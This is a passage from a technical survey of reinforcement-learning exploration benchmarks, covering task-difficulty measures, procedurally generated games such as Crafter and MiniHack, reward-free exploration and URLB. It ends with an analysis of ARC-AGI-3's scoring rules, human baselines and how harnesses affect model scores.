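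These results seem to conflict with BRIDGE, where the effective horizon predicted DQN's learning quite well, even for games with image observations. The range of tasks may explain the difference. BRIDGE includes some tasks that are trivial for random exploration and others that are practically impossible, and a rough measure can put those in order. Pharos compares fewer kinds of task, adds randomness to some of them and deliberately changes the observation. The effective horizon is more useful for filtering out trivial tasks than for ranking several similar ones.

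### Measures that use random policies

The states of a robot arm are continuous, so nobody can list them. Some researchers instead generate thousands of neural networks with random weights, let each one control the robot without any training, and look at the returns. One such measure is *policy information capacity* (PIC):

PIC = H(R) − average over policies of H(R | policy)

H(R) is the entropy of the returns from all policies together, and H(R | policy) is the entropy of the returns from one policy. If half the random policies always score 1 and the other half always score 0, PIC is ln 2, or about 0.69. If every policy scores 1 in a random half of its episodes and 0 in the rest, PIC is 0. A high value should indicate an easy task, because the policy strongly influences the outcome. *Policy-optimal information capacity* (POIC) replaces the return with a measure of how close each episode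 came to the best possible return.

Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, checked these measures on tasks whose order of difficulty they already knew. A simulated arm had to reach a random target. The arm had one 1-metre link, one 1.65-metre link, or two links with a total length of 1.65 metres. Two joints are harder to control than one, and a longer link makes a small error at the joint larger at the tip. Each arm had a version with dense rewards, which improved as the tip got closer to the target, and a version with sparse rewards, which improved only when the tip reached it.

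Training confirmed the expected order of difficulty. SAC, a standard learning algorithm for continuous control, learned fastest with the short single link and slowest with two links, and it learned faster with dense rewards than with sparse ones. With two links and sparse rewards, it failed completely until the experimenters added a technique that also learns from targets the arm reaches by accident. The table shows the difficulty estimated from 10,000 random policies.

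| Arm | PIC, dense | PIC, sparse | POIC, dense | POIC, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | 4.01 | 0.085 | 0.0026 | 0.0020 |
| One link, 1.65 m | 4.15 | 0.071 | 0.0041 | 0.0012 |
| Two links, 1.65 m | 4.20 | 0.046 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 |

With sparse rewards, both measures put the arms in the right order. With dense rewards, PIC reversed the order completely, rating the two-link arm as easiest, and POIC rated the longer single link as easier than the shorter one. POIC also rated the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although the sparse version was the one SAC couldn't solve without help.

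Nkhumise and colleagues attribute PIC's error to the lack of any learning or exploration. If good policies are rare, almost all the random ones come from the bad region, and their returns give little information about how hard it is to leave that region. Part of the error may also come from how they estimated entropy. They sorted returns into 100,000 bins but ran each policy for only 500 episodes, so a single policy's returns can fill at most 500 bins and have an entropy of at most ln 500, or 6.2. The combined returns of all the policies can have an entropy of up to 11.5. When rewards are dense and returns rarely repeat, PIC could therefore be high even if all the policies were equally good.

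One proposal is to recalculate the measures at intervals during training, around the policy the agent has learned so far. This would take exploration into account, but the result would then depend on the learning algorithm. Another proposal is to measure how far random policies are from the optimal one, which requires knowing the optimal policy in advance.

### Choosing tasks in practice

The diameter and value norm are practical for small tasks with known rules, where they help ensure variety. They shouldn't be used to decide which of two tasks is harder. They also become slow to compute as tasks grow. With ten times as many states, the value norm takes about 100 times as long and the diameter about 3,000 times as long. PIC and POIC are easy to compute for large tasks, but they failed on such simple robot arms that they are not a sound basis for choosing a benchmark.

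If a task has no randomness and a program can list all its states, the most informative check is to compare the bounds for random and systematic exploration. Otherwise, designers have to train agents. They can run PPO and DQN with ordinary random exploration and keep the tasks where both fail within the planned budget, provided that a human or a search program has shown that the task can be solved. Using more than one learner is important because A3C can fail on a game like Freeway that DQN can learn.

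Designers should also repeat these runs with a simpler form of observation. On an 8×8 Frozen Lake, DQN scored 0.96 when it received coordinates but zero when it received an image, with the same exploration method. PPO also scored zero with images, so the image runs alone would have led designers to classify the task as hard exploration, even though the grid has only 64 squares.

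## Generated worlds and tests without reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, the map never changes and the agent earns points while it explores. A benchmark designer can instead have a program generate a new world for each episode and withhold all rewards until exploration is over.

### A new layout in every episode

In *procedural generation*, a program builds a world from fixed rules and a random number called the *seed*. Each seed gives a different layout, but a key still opens a door wherever the key is. Memorised routes don't help in a new layout, so the agent has to learn once how this type of world works and then search each layout for what it needs.

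MiniGrid is a simple example. *BabyAI* (2018), a study of language learning that uses MiniGrid, describes a grid in which each square holds at most one object, such as a wall, door, key, ball or box. In most tasks, the agent sees only part of the grid. According to *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022), an agent that reaches the goal receives

reward = 1 − 0.9 × steps used / steps allowed

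An agent that finishes a task in half the allowed steps gets a reward of 0.55, and one that runs out of time gets 0. Experimenters can make the tasks harder by adding rooms or enlarging them, and *Rank the Episodes* (2021) compares algorithms at several levels of difficulty this way.

*MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) reports that the methods of the time could already solve every MiniGrid task. Researchers still use MiniGrid, and *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) lists its MultiRoom task among the hard ones. Samvelyan and colleagues built MiniHack as an alternative. It generates small levels from the monsters, objects and terrain of NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game. An experimenter can start with the ordinary MultiRoom task and add monsters, lock the doors or replace the walls with lava.

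MiniHack has 44 navigation tasks and a set of skill tasks with 75 actions. To put on a ring in a skill task, the agent has to choose the right action, then the ring, then a hand. Samvelyan and colleagues note that most leading exploration methods looked for new states, whereas these tasks also require trying new actions in familiar states.

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) made the full game of NetHack available to learning agents. The game has more than 50 levels and 93 actions, and successful games by experts usually last tens of thousands of turns. Researchers must report the average score over 1,000 games with seeds not used in training, and the agent may not save and reload during the test. The game's own score measures progress only roughly, since experts can win while deliberately keeping it low. A smaller task called "scout" instead rewards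 the agent for discovering new parts of the dungeon, which is closer to measuring coverage.

Küttler and colleagues argue that Go-Explore doesn't suit NetHack because it depends on returning to places from earlier episodes. A room from one episode may not exist in the next. Randomness alone wouldn't rule out Go-Explore, since the version with a learned policy coped with sticky actions.

### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

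Counting visits to complete states works no better in a generated world than in a video game, because almost no complete state recurs. If the bonus 1/√N(s) counts only the agent's position, the agent eventually visits every square of the grid many times, and the bonus becomes small everywhere even though the goal has moved.

An *episodic bonus* avoids this problem by starting its counts afresh in each episode. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared it with a *lifetime bonus*, which they call global and which keeps its counts throughout training. For a feature x, such as the agent's position, they used

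- lifetime bonus = 1/√N(x)
- episodic bonus = 1 on the first visit to x in an episode, and 0 after that

They tested both on a version of MultiRoom with six rooms and lava for walls. Touching the lava ends the episode, and the only reward is at the goal. Agents without a bonus scored close to zero. The table shows rewards averaged over five seeds as the number of different maps increases.

| Maps used in training | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
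|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new one every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With one map, the lifetime bonus looks like the better method. With ten maps, it is almost useless.

The episodic bonus has its own weakness. Suppose ten corridors lead out of a room, one ends in a reward, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one. Every corridor gives the same episodic bonus every time, so the agent has no incentive to switch and has a one in ten chance of settling on the right one. A lifetime bonus shrinks in each corridor the agent has tried, which makes the others more attractive. In a MiniHack task with a single fixed map of corridors, agents with the lifetime bonus scored 0.96, while agents with the episodic bonus averaged 0.10 and varied widely between seeds.

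These results depend on what the bonus counts, not only on the number of maps. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 on MultiRoom with a new map in every episode, and the episodic bonus scored 0.59. The message "The door opens!" indicates progress on any map, but a square next to the goal on one map may be far from it on another. They conclude that a lifetime bonus works if the same features are valuable on every map. If the valuable features change, the agent may have used up the bonus for a feature before it reaches the map where that feature matters.

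Multiplying the two bonuses gives some of the benefits of both. If the lifetime count for a square is 100, the agent gets 0.1 for its first visit in an episode and nothing for the second. This combination scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on the four tasks it was tested on, including the corridors and both versions of MultiRoom with endless maps.

Counting positions or messages requires knowledge of the game, so Henaff and colleagues also tested bonuses that learn their own features. They used RND as the lifetime bonus and E3B as the episodic one. RND did well on Montezuma's Revenge and E3B did badly, but E3B beat RND in Habitat, a realistic simulator in which the agent explores a different building each time. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge but fell short of E3B in Habitat.

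On 16 generated MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's bonus by RND's gave a clearly higher median score than E3B alone, but adding the two bonuses didn't. RND's bonus shrinks over training while E3B's resets each episode, so E3B's soon dominates the sum.

These results make it harder to generalise from Atari. RND became well known for its performance on a game with one fixed map, the setting that best suits a lifetime bonus.

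### Crafter's list of achievements

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 squares, and the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent has to find food and water, sleep safely and fight off monsters.

Crafter has 22 achievements. The agent gets 1 point the first time it unlocks each one in an episode, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. Some achievements are independent, such as drinking water and collecting wood, so they test how broadly an agent explores. Others form long chains of prerequisites. To collect a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

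The Crafter score combines the success rates for all the achievements:

score = exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. The formula favours unlocking a wide variety of achievements over unlocking fewer of them reliably. An agent that unlocks half of the 22 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the others scores 9.0. An agent that unlocks each of the 22 in 10 per cent of its episodes scores 10, although it unlocks only a fifth as many achievements per episode.

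It can therefore rank agents differently than return does, as Hafner's results show. Each agent had 1 million steps, and the last three received no reward.

| Player | Score | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| RND | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random action | 1.6% | 2.1 |

RND had only a third of random action's return, but it sometimes collected stone and occasionally coal, which random action almost never did. The score also covers all of training, while the return covers only the last 100,000 steps, by which time an agent without rewards may have stopped repeating its early discoveries.

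As a measure of exploration, the score still has several weaknesses:

- **It mixes discovery with repetition.** Raising a success rate from 0 to 1 per cent adds 0.69 to the sum in the formula, and raising it from 1 to 90 per cent adds 3.8. An agent that finds something once and moves on gets almost no credit.
- **Some achievements need no deliberate exploration.** The random agent woke up safely after sleeping in 93.6 per cent of its episodes, compared with 7.8 per cent for RND. If RND had matched that rate, its score would have been about 2.4 and it would have beaten Plan2Explore.
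- **The list contains only what the designer chose to include.** In a longer run of 50 million steps, DreamerV2 learned to dig tunnels and build bridges, but no achievement recognises either.

The 22 separate success rates are more informative than the score, because they show how far along each chain an agent got.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Craftax* that Crafter's limit of 1 million steps makes the benchmark mainly a test of sample efficiency. They wrote a version, Craftax-Classic, that runs about 250 times faster. PPO, which has no exploration bonus, reached 90 per cent of the maximum return there in 1 billion steps, compared with about 19 per cent in Hafner's experiments. The new version differs slightly from the original and can describe the world in numbers instead of an image, but the larger budget probably explains most of the gain. *CrafterDojo* (2025) compares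 Crafter's role to that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use for quick checks before harder tests.

The full version of Craftax is much harder, with nine floors and 65 achievements. The effects of its coloured potions change in every episode, so the agent has to test them again each time. In the 2024 experiments, none of three exploration bonuses improved PPO's return within 1 billion steps, and E3B significantly lowered it, although an episodic bonus might be expected to help in a generated world. Matthews and colleagues suspect that Craftax gives rewards often enough for agents to learn without a bonus, which may then just distract them. But the E3B agents succeeded more often than any others at eating a plant they had grown, which is one of the hardest achievements in the original game, and this difference can't be seen in total return.

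Return in Craftax also depends on how its designers set the rewards. At first they gave 1 point for every achievement, and agents learned to avoid the dungeons because they usually died there. The designers then raised the harder achievements to 3, 5 or 8 points to encourage agents to enter the dungeons. An agent that does so may therefore be responding to the points instead of exploring on its own.

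### Exploring before the tasks are known

Crafter's track without rewards judges agents by what they do while they explore. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, judge them by what the collected experience is good for afterwards:

1. The agent explores for K episodes without any reward and records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
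2. The experimenter supplies a reward function, which defines a task.
3. A planning algorithm computes a policy for this task from the recorded data alone.
4. The experimenter can repeat steps 2 and 3 with as many other tasks as they like.

As in a PAC guarantee, every resulting policy's return must be within ε of the best possible, and the measure is the sample complexity K.

A reward-free test separates exploration from exploitation much better than return does. In an ordinary test, the robot on the five-by-five grid can score well early on by settling for the small prize next to its starting square. In a reward-free test, there is no prize, and the experimenter may later ask the robot to reach any square. After the exploration phase, the robot takes no further actions in the environment, so it can't make up for poor exploration. If all agents use the same planning algorithm, differences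 in their results come from the data they gathered.

Preparing for every possible task has a price. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes an agent needs in the worst case is about

- SAH²/ε² if it knows the reward function in advance;
- at least S²AH²/ε² if it doesn't.

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon. The difference is a factor of S, which is 25 on the robot's grid. With one known task, the agent only needs to estimate how good each action is on average, but to prepare for any task, it has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each possible next state. Jin and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes when ε is small, which matches the lower bound except in the power of H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improves on this with a simpler method that directly reduces the error in the estimated value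 of any policy under any reward.

The agent needs less exploration if the later tasks come from a fixed list. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for which the amount of exploration needed grows in proportion to S and only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Going from 10 tasks to 1,000 would triple that logarithm. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reaches the conclusion in its title for *linear* problems, in which transitions and rewards depend linearly on a known set of features.

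The theory also indicates how an agent should divide its visits among states. Jin and colleagues' algorithm can ignore a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes, because what happens there barely affects the average return. For every other state, the algorithm learns policies that try to reach that state. It then collects data by choosing at random among all these policies. If some policy could try a given action in one of these states with probability P, the algorithm does so with probability at least P/(2SAH). States that are harder to reach therefore need fewer visits, whereas coverage and visitation entropy treat all states alike.

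### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

These guarantees apply to tasks with a limited number of states. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) is a practical two-phase test for simulated robots. An agent first explores for up to 2 million steps with only an exploration bonus and then trains for 100,000 steps on a task with rewards.

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB) has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

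- **Walker**, a two-legged robot, has to stand, walk, run or flip.
- **Quadruped**, a four-legged robot, has to stand, walk, run or jump.
- **Jaco**, a robot arm, has to reach one of four targets.

Laskin and colleagues tested eight exploration methods, using the same underlying learning algorithm and ten seeds for each. They scored each result as a percentage of the score achieved by an agent trained on the task's reward for 2 million steps. The best methods reached 40 to 70 per cent.

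The results depended heavily on what the agent observed. The table shows scores on the Quadruped walking task after 2 million steps of exploration and 100,000 steps with rewards.

| Observation | No exploration phase | ICM | Ensemble disagreement | RND | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing the robot | 229 | 143 | 721 | 826 | 434 |
| Camera image | 151 | 231 | 145 | 294 | 122 |

Exploring by ensemble disagreement tripled the score with numeric observations but did not help with images, while exploring with ICM lowered the score with numeric observations and helped with images. Laskin and colleagues name APT and a related method, ProtoRL, as the leaders for numeric observations. But in their detailed results after 2 million steps, ensemble disagreement scored higher than APT on all eight Quadruped and Jaco tasks, though some differences are small.

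Lengthening the exploration phase left performance unchanged or lowered it in 9 of 18 comparisons, which grouped the methods by type. With numeric observations, extending RND's exploration from 100,000 to 2 million steps raised its average score on the Quadruped tasks from 315 to 671 but lowered it on the Jaco tasks from 148 to 113.

The design of URLB may explain part of this. In the theoretical protocol, the agent's recorded data is all available when the task arrives, but URLB discards that data and keeps only the agent's neural networks. An agent could therefore explore thoroughly but finish with a policy that is a poor starting point for the task. The agent also explores again during its 100,000 steps with rewards. URLB thus measures how quickly an agent adapts after exploring, which depends only partly on how well it explored.

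*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports nearly optimal results from images, using an agent that learns a model of its environment. It also points out that the environment is almost identical in both phases, which makes the benchmark easier for this type of agent. A learned model keeps some of what the agent discovered about how the robot moves, even if the final exploration policy doesn't help with the task.

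### How later tasks can favour a method

In the example of the ten rooms with light switches, agent C visited every room and agent D tried every combination of switches in five of them. C has better data for later tasks that require reaching a particular room, while D has better data for tasks that require setting a pattern of lights in its five rooms. Which agent has the better data therefore depends on the tasks the experimenter picks, even if the tasks are withheld during exploration.

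URLB has a similar bias. Its tasks concern posture, speed, jumps and the position of a robot's hand, and none requires the agent to find a distant place. A method that produces many different movements may do well on URLB but badly in a maze.

The rule for ending an episode can also reveal the task before any reward appears. In the walking tasks of OpenAI Gym, an older collection of environments, an episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent that seeks variety therefore learns to stay upright, which is most of what the later tasks require. URLB's episodes have a fixed length, so a fallen robot can keep collecting bonuses. Laskin and colleagues think this is why methods that learn a small set of distinguishable skills did poorly on their benchmark. These methods may fill the set with different ways of lying on the ground, if those are the easiest skills to tell apart.

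*Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems* (Chalumeau, Flajolet and colleagues, 2022) gives results for one of these skill-learning methods, DIAYN, and for TD3, a standard algorithm trained to maximize the task's reward. DIAYN did better in a maze where the direct way to the exit is blocked, since reaching many different places helps an agent find a way out. Its median score was −96, compared with −129 for TD3 (scores closer to zero are better). TD3 did better in a task where a four-legged robot has to run forward as fast as possible and get around a trap. It scored 1,131 and DIAYN scored 949, since reaching many different places doesn't teach a robot to run fast in one direction.

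## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games scored by the number of actions

The ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Its designers built 135 small games by hand, each meant to be unlike the others. The rules change from game to game, whereas a new seed in MiniGrid or Crafter changes only the layout of the world. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time.

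The foundation's two earlier benchmarks consist of static puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few worked examples. The test-taker has all the evidence from the start, whereas players in ARC-AGI-3 have to gather it by acting.

### The games

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player takes one action, which can be one of five keys, an undo or a click on any cell, depending on the game. The game waits for the player, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, because the designers wanted players to rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals.

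A language model receives the grid as text. Its only instructions are that it is playing a game, should try to win, and must reply with its next action. The games come in three sets:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play;
- 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models;
- 55 fully private games, reserved for its competition.

The public games are easier than the hidden ones, which deliberately use mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores can mean, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replayed its own moves in Atari.

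### Design rules against luck and repetition

Three of the design rules matter most for exploration. The first is novelty. The designers consider two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. For two 100-line solutions, that means a joint program of 100 lines or fewer. An agent that has explored one game should therefore know little about the next.

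The second rule is that luck must not be enough to win a level. A program plays each game at random for up to 50,000 steps to check that no level is won by chance, then for up to a million steps to check the levels after the tutorial. To estimate how often random play would win, the designers also build a graph of the states a player can reach. They accept a level if the estimate is at most once in 10,000 attempts, though tutorials may be easier. Random play wins the first level of ls20, a public game, once in 355 attempts, so that level is easier to win by chance than the five-by-five robot grid.

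The third rule is that a game must not consist of a single mechanic that grows larger or harder from level to level. Deep Sea would break this rule. An agent that has understood the mechanic on a small level has little left to discover on a big one, which then mainly tests planning. However, because each level of an ARC-AGI-3 game differs from the last in several ways, nobody can draw a scaling curve for the benchmark.

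The random runs don't rule out success by searching every state. StochasticGoose won a preview contest in summer 2025 with a score of 12.58 per cent. It trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture and concentrated on those. The runner-up built a map of the states it had seen. This brute-force approach collapsed once the organisers began to score action efficiency, as StochasticGoose's developer, Dries Smit, discussed in an interview with Tim Scarfe. If a level has 500 states and a person solves it in 20 actions, an agent that visits every state needs 25 times as many actions as the person.

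### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). Let h be the number of actions in the human baseline for a level and a the number the agent took. The technical report defines

level score S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A level the agent doesn't finish scores 0. In a game with n levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If the agent completes the first k levels, then

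game score = min[(1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ)/(1 + … + n)]

The benchmark score is the average over all games. For each level, h is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle counts when the number of players is even. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this partly measured luck, because on one level of one game an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution.

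If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the level score is (20/40)² = 0.25. Without the square it would be 0.5, which the designers thought too generous for taking twice as many actions as a person.

Here is a game with three levels, shorter than any real one:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.3225 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
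| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 |

The weighted sum is 1.3225 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.8225, and dividing by 6 gives 80 per cent. If the agent had never finished level 3, it would have scored 30 per cent. An agent that played the first two levels with maximum efficiency but never finished the third would have a weighted average of 66 per cent, which the first term in the formula reduces to 50 per cent.

The published rules are inconsistent about the maximum level score. Squaring the cap of 1.15 gives 1.3225, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the maximum as 1.15. With a maximum of 1.15, the example game would score 77.5 per cent.

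Extra credit on some levels can make up for poor play on others. Under the technical report's formula, an agent with the maximum score on levels 1 and 3 could take 33 actions on level 2 and still get 100 per cent for the game. A score of 100 per cent therefore doesn't require matching or beating the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This rule lowers scores most for agents that explore heavily at the start, because an agent can't reach later levels without finishing earlier ones. Suppose an agent needs 60 actions on level 1 of the example game, where people need 10, and then plays as well as a person. It would score 84 per cent without the cut-off and 0 with it. The designers call the effect on scores negligible because a level finished after the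 cut-off would earn at most 4 per cent, but they overlook the points lost on later levels.

### How good the human baseline is

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. In the public set, all ten people who played r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Adding up the published figures for all 25 public games gives 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

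The forum writer momom2 objects that the baseline includes only people who succeeded, while squaring lowers the score for anything below their level and the cap gives no extra credit for anything far above it. momom2 is right that 100 per cent is a higher standard than an ordinary first-time player reaches. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score about 48 per cent on the public set. But models scored below 1 per cent at launch, which was a clear failure even against 48 per cent.

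### Costs that the score leaves out

RHAE counts only the actions that an agent sends to the game, not its reasoning, code execution or other internal work. An agent may think for an hour before each move and try out thousands of moves in a simulation it has written without affecting its score. This scoring is sensible when actions are expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory, but agents with the same score can have very different computing costs.

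The action count also combines exploration with execution. Suppose a player who already knows the rules of a level needs 12 actions, a first-time human needs 20 and an agent needs 40. The agent took twice as many actions as the human, but 3.5 times as many beyond the first 12 (28 compared with 8). ARC Prize has estimates of the shortest solutions and notes that the gap between them and the best first attempts reflects exploration and learning, but RHAE doesn't use these estimates. Even if it did, the extra actions would include mistakes in execution as well as experiments.

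### From half a per cent to 100

The table shows verified scores on the semi-private set. A *harness* is the software around a language model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

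| Tested | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the dates and scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Standard scores for the last three models. The *Results* page doesn't list which harness was used for Fable 5.2's 97.7 per cent, but Faisal's lower Standard score implies that it was the adapter.

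Progress was slow at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize examined 160 replays from the two models, along with the models' written reasoning. Some agents noticed what an action did in one place but didn't connect it to a general rule. Others mistook the game for one they knew, or passed the first level without learning anything that helped on the next.

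GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels, presumably in the adapter runs. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This approach is very different from that of the language models that followed one branch of a tree to the bottom without checking the others.

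More reasoning made Astra cheaper to run with the Standard harness. It scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort for $26,098. The cost fell because better play took fewer moves, and so fewer calls to the model. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received roughly $130 for a session in which they played about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

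### What the model is allowed to remember

OpenAI had investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score before Astra appeared. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness:

1. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans and hypotheses behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.
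2. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 frames fit, and the model lost its early experiments.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

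An agent that forgets its experiments has to repeat them, and RHAE counts the repeated actions against it. The low score therefore reflected poor exploration by the whole system and was only partly due to the model's limits. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, since a competitor's model had just taken the lead. Its 38.3 per cent was also still below its own estimate for the average human tester. But ARC Prize's own comparison on the hidden games supports that conclusion. At the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter.

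TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. It also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78 per cent. Those scores come from different harnesses, so the difference overstates how much the models improved. With the Standard harness for both models, the score still rose from 7.78 to 62.7 per cent.

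The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2 in the adapter. The two harnesses test somewhat different abilities. The Standard harness rewards a model that writes good notes for itself, while the adapter is closer to how companies deploy their models.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, does not accept harnesses that were built for ARC-AGI-3 or that contain knowledge of its format. The Decoder quotes him as accepting general settings available to all customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, even though differences between providers' settings create "a potential parity issue". This rule works for comparing products, but having both scores is more useful for studying exploration, because the difference between them shows how much a model depends on remembering its own reasoning.

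### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Outside researchers can't run their own harnesses on the semi-private set, so they mostly test on the 25 public games, where several have reached nearly 100 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness in which the agent writes down its theory of the game as a computer program:

1. **Hypothesise.** The agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
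2. **Check.** The harness replays all past actions through the program and lists every wrong prediction.
3. **Plan.** The agent searches for a route to its goal inside the program. The goal can be to win the level or to reach a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
4. **Act.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict.

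With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 per cent and finished all 183 levels, using 57 per cent as many actions in total as humans did. It scored 58.7 per cent in Claude Code, an ordinary coding harness where it could also write programs and keep notes.

Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time and tested the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

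| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete harness | 72.9% |
| No check against past actions | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose | 58.8% |
| No check during a plan | 52.4% |

On one level of ls20, the agent without the search tool had a program that predicted every past move correctly, but it planned its route by hand. It took 233 actions, compared with 65 with the search. Both versions had accurate rules by then, so most of this difference must come from planning, but the extra actions affect the score just as wasted experiments would. Checking the theory against the game during a plan is more directly relevant to exploration. Without this check, agents often continued a plan after the game had contradicted their theory, and such moves made up 58 per cent of all actions.

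Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested similar ideas with less dramatic results. All four variants let the agent run code, but they differed in whether it had to maintain a program of the game, simplify it and check it against past observations. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a stronger model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of variant. The variant with all the requirements always came first, sometimes narrowly. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed every public level at about 99 per cent RHAE, using fewer than half as many actions as people. At maximum effort, the agent that only had to describe the game in words also completed every level, using 41 per cent fewer actions than people. A specialised harness may therefore matter less as models improve.

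NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 per cent. The 30 per cent matches Opus 5's verified score on the hidden games, while the 100 per cent was scored on the public games. The public games are easier, which may explain part of the increase.

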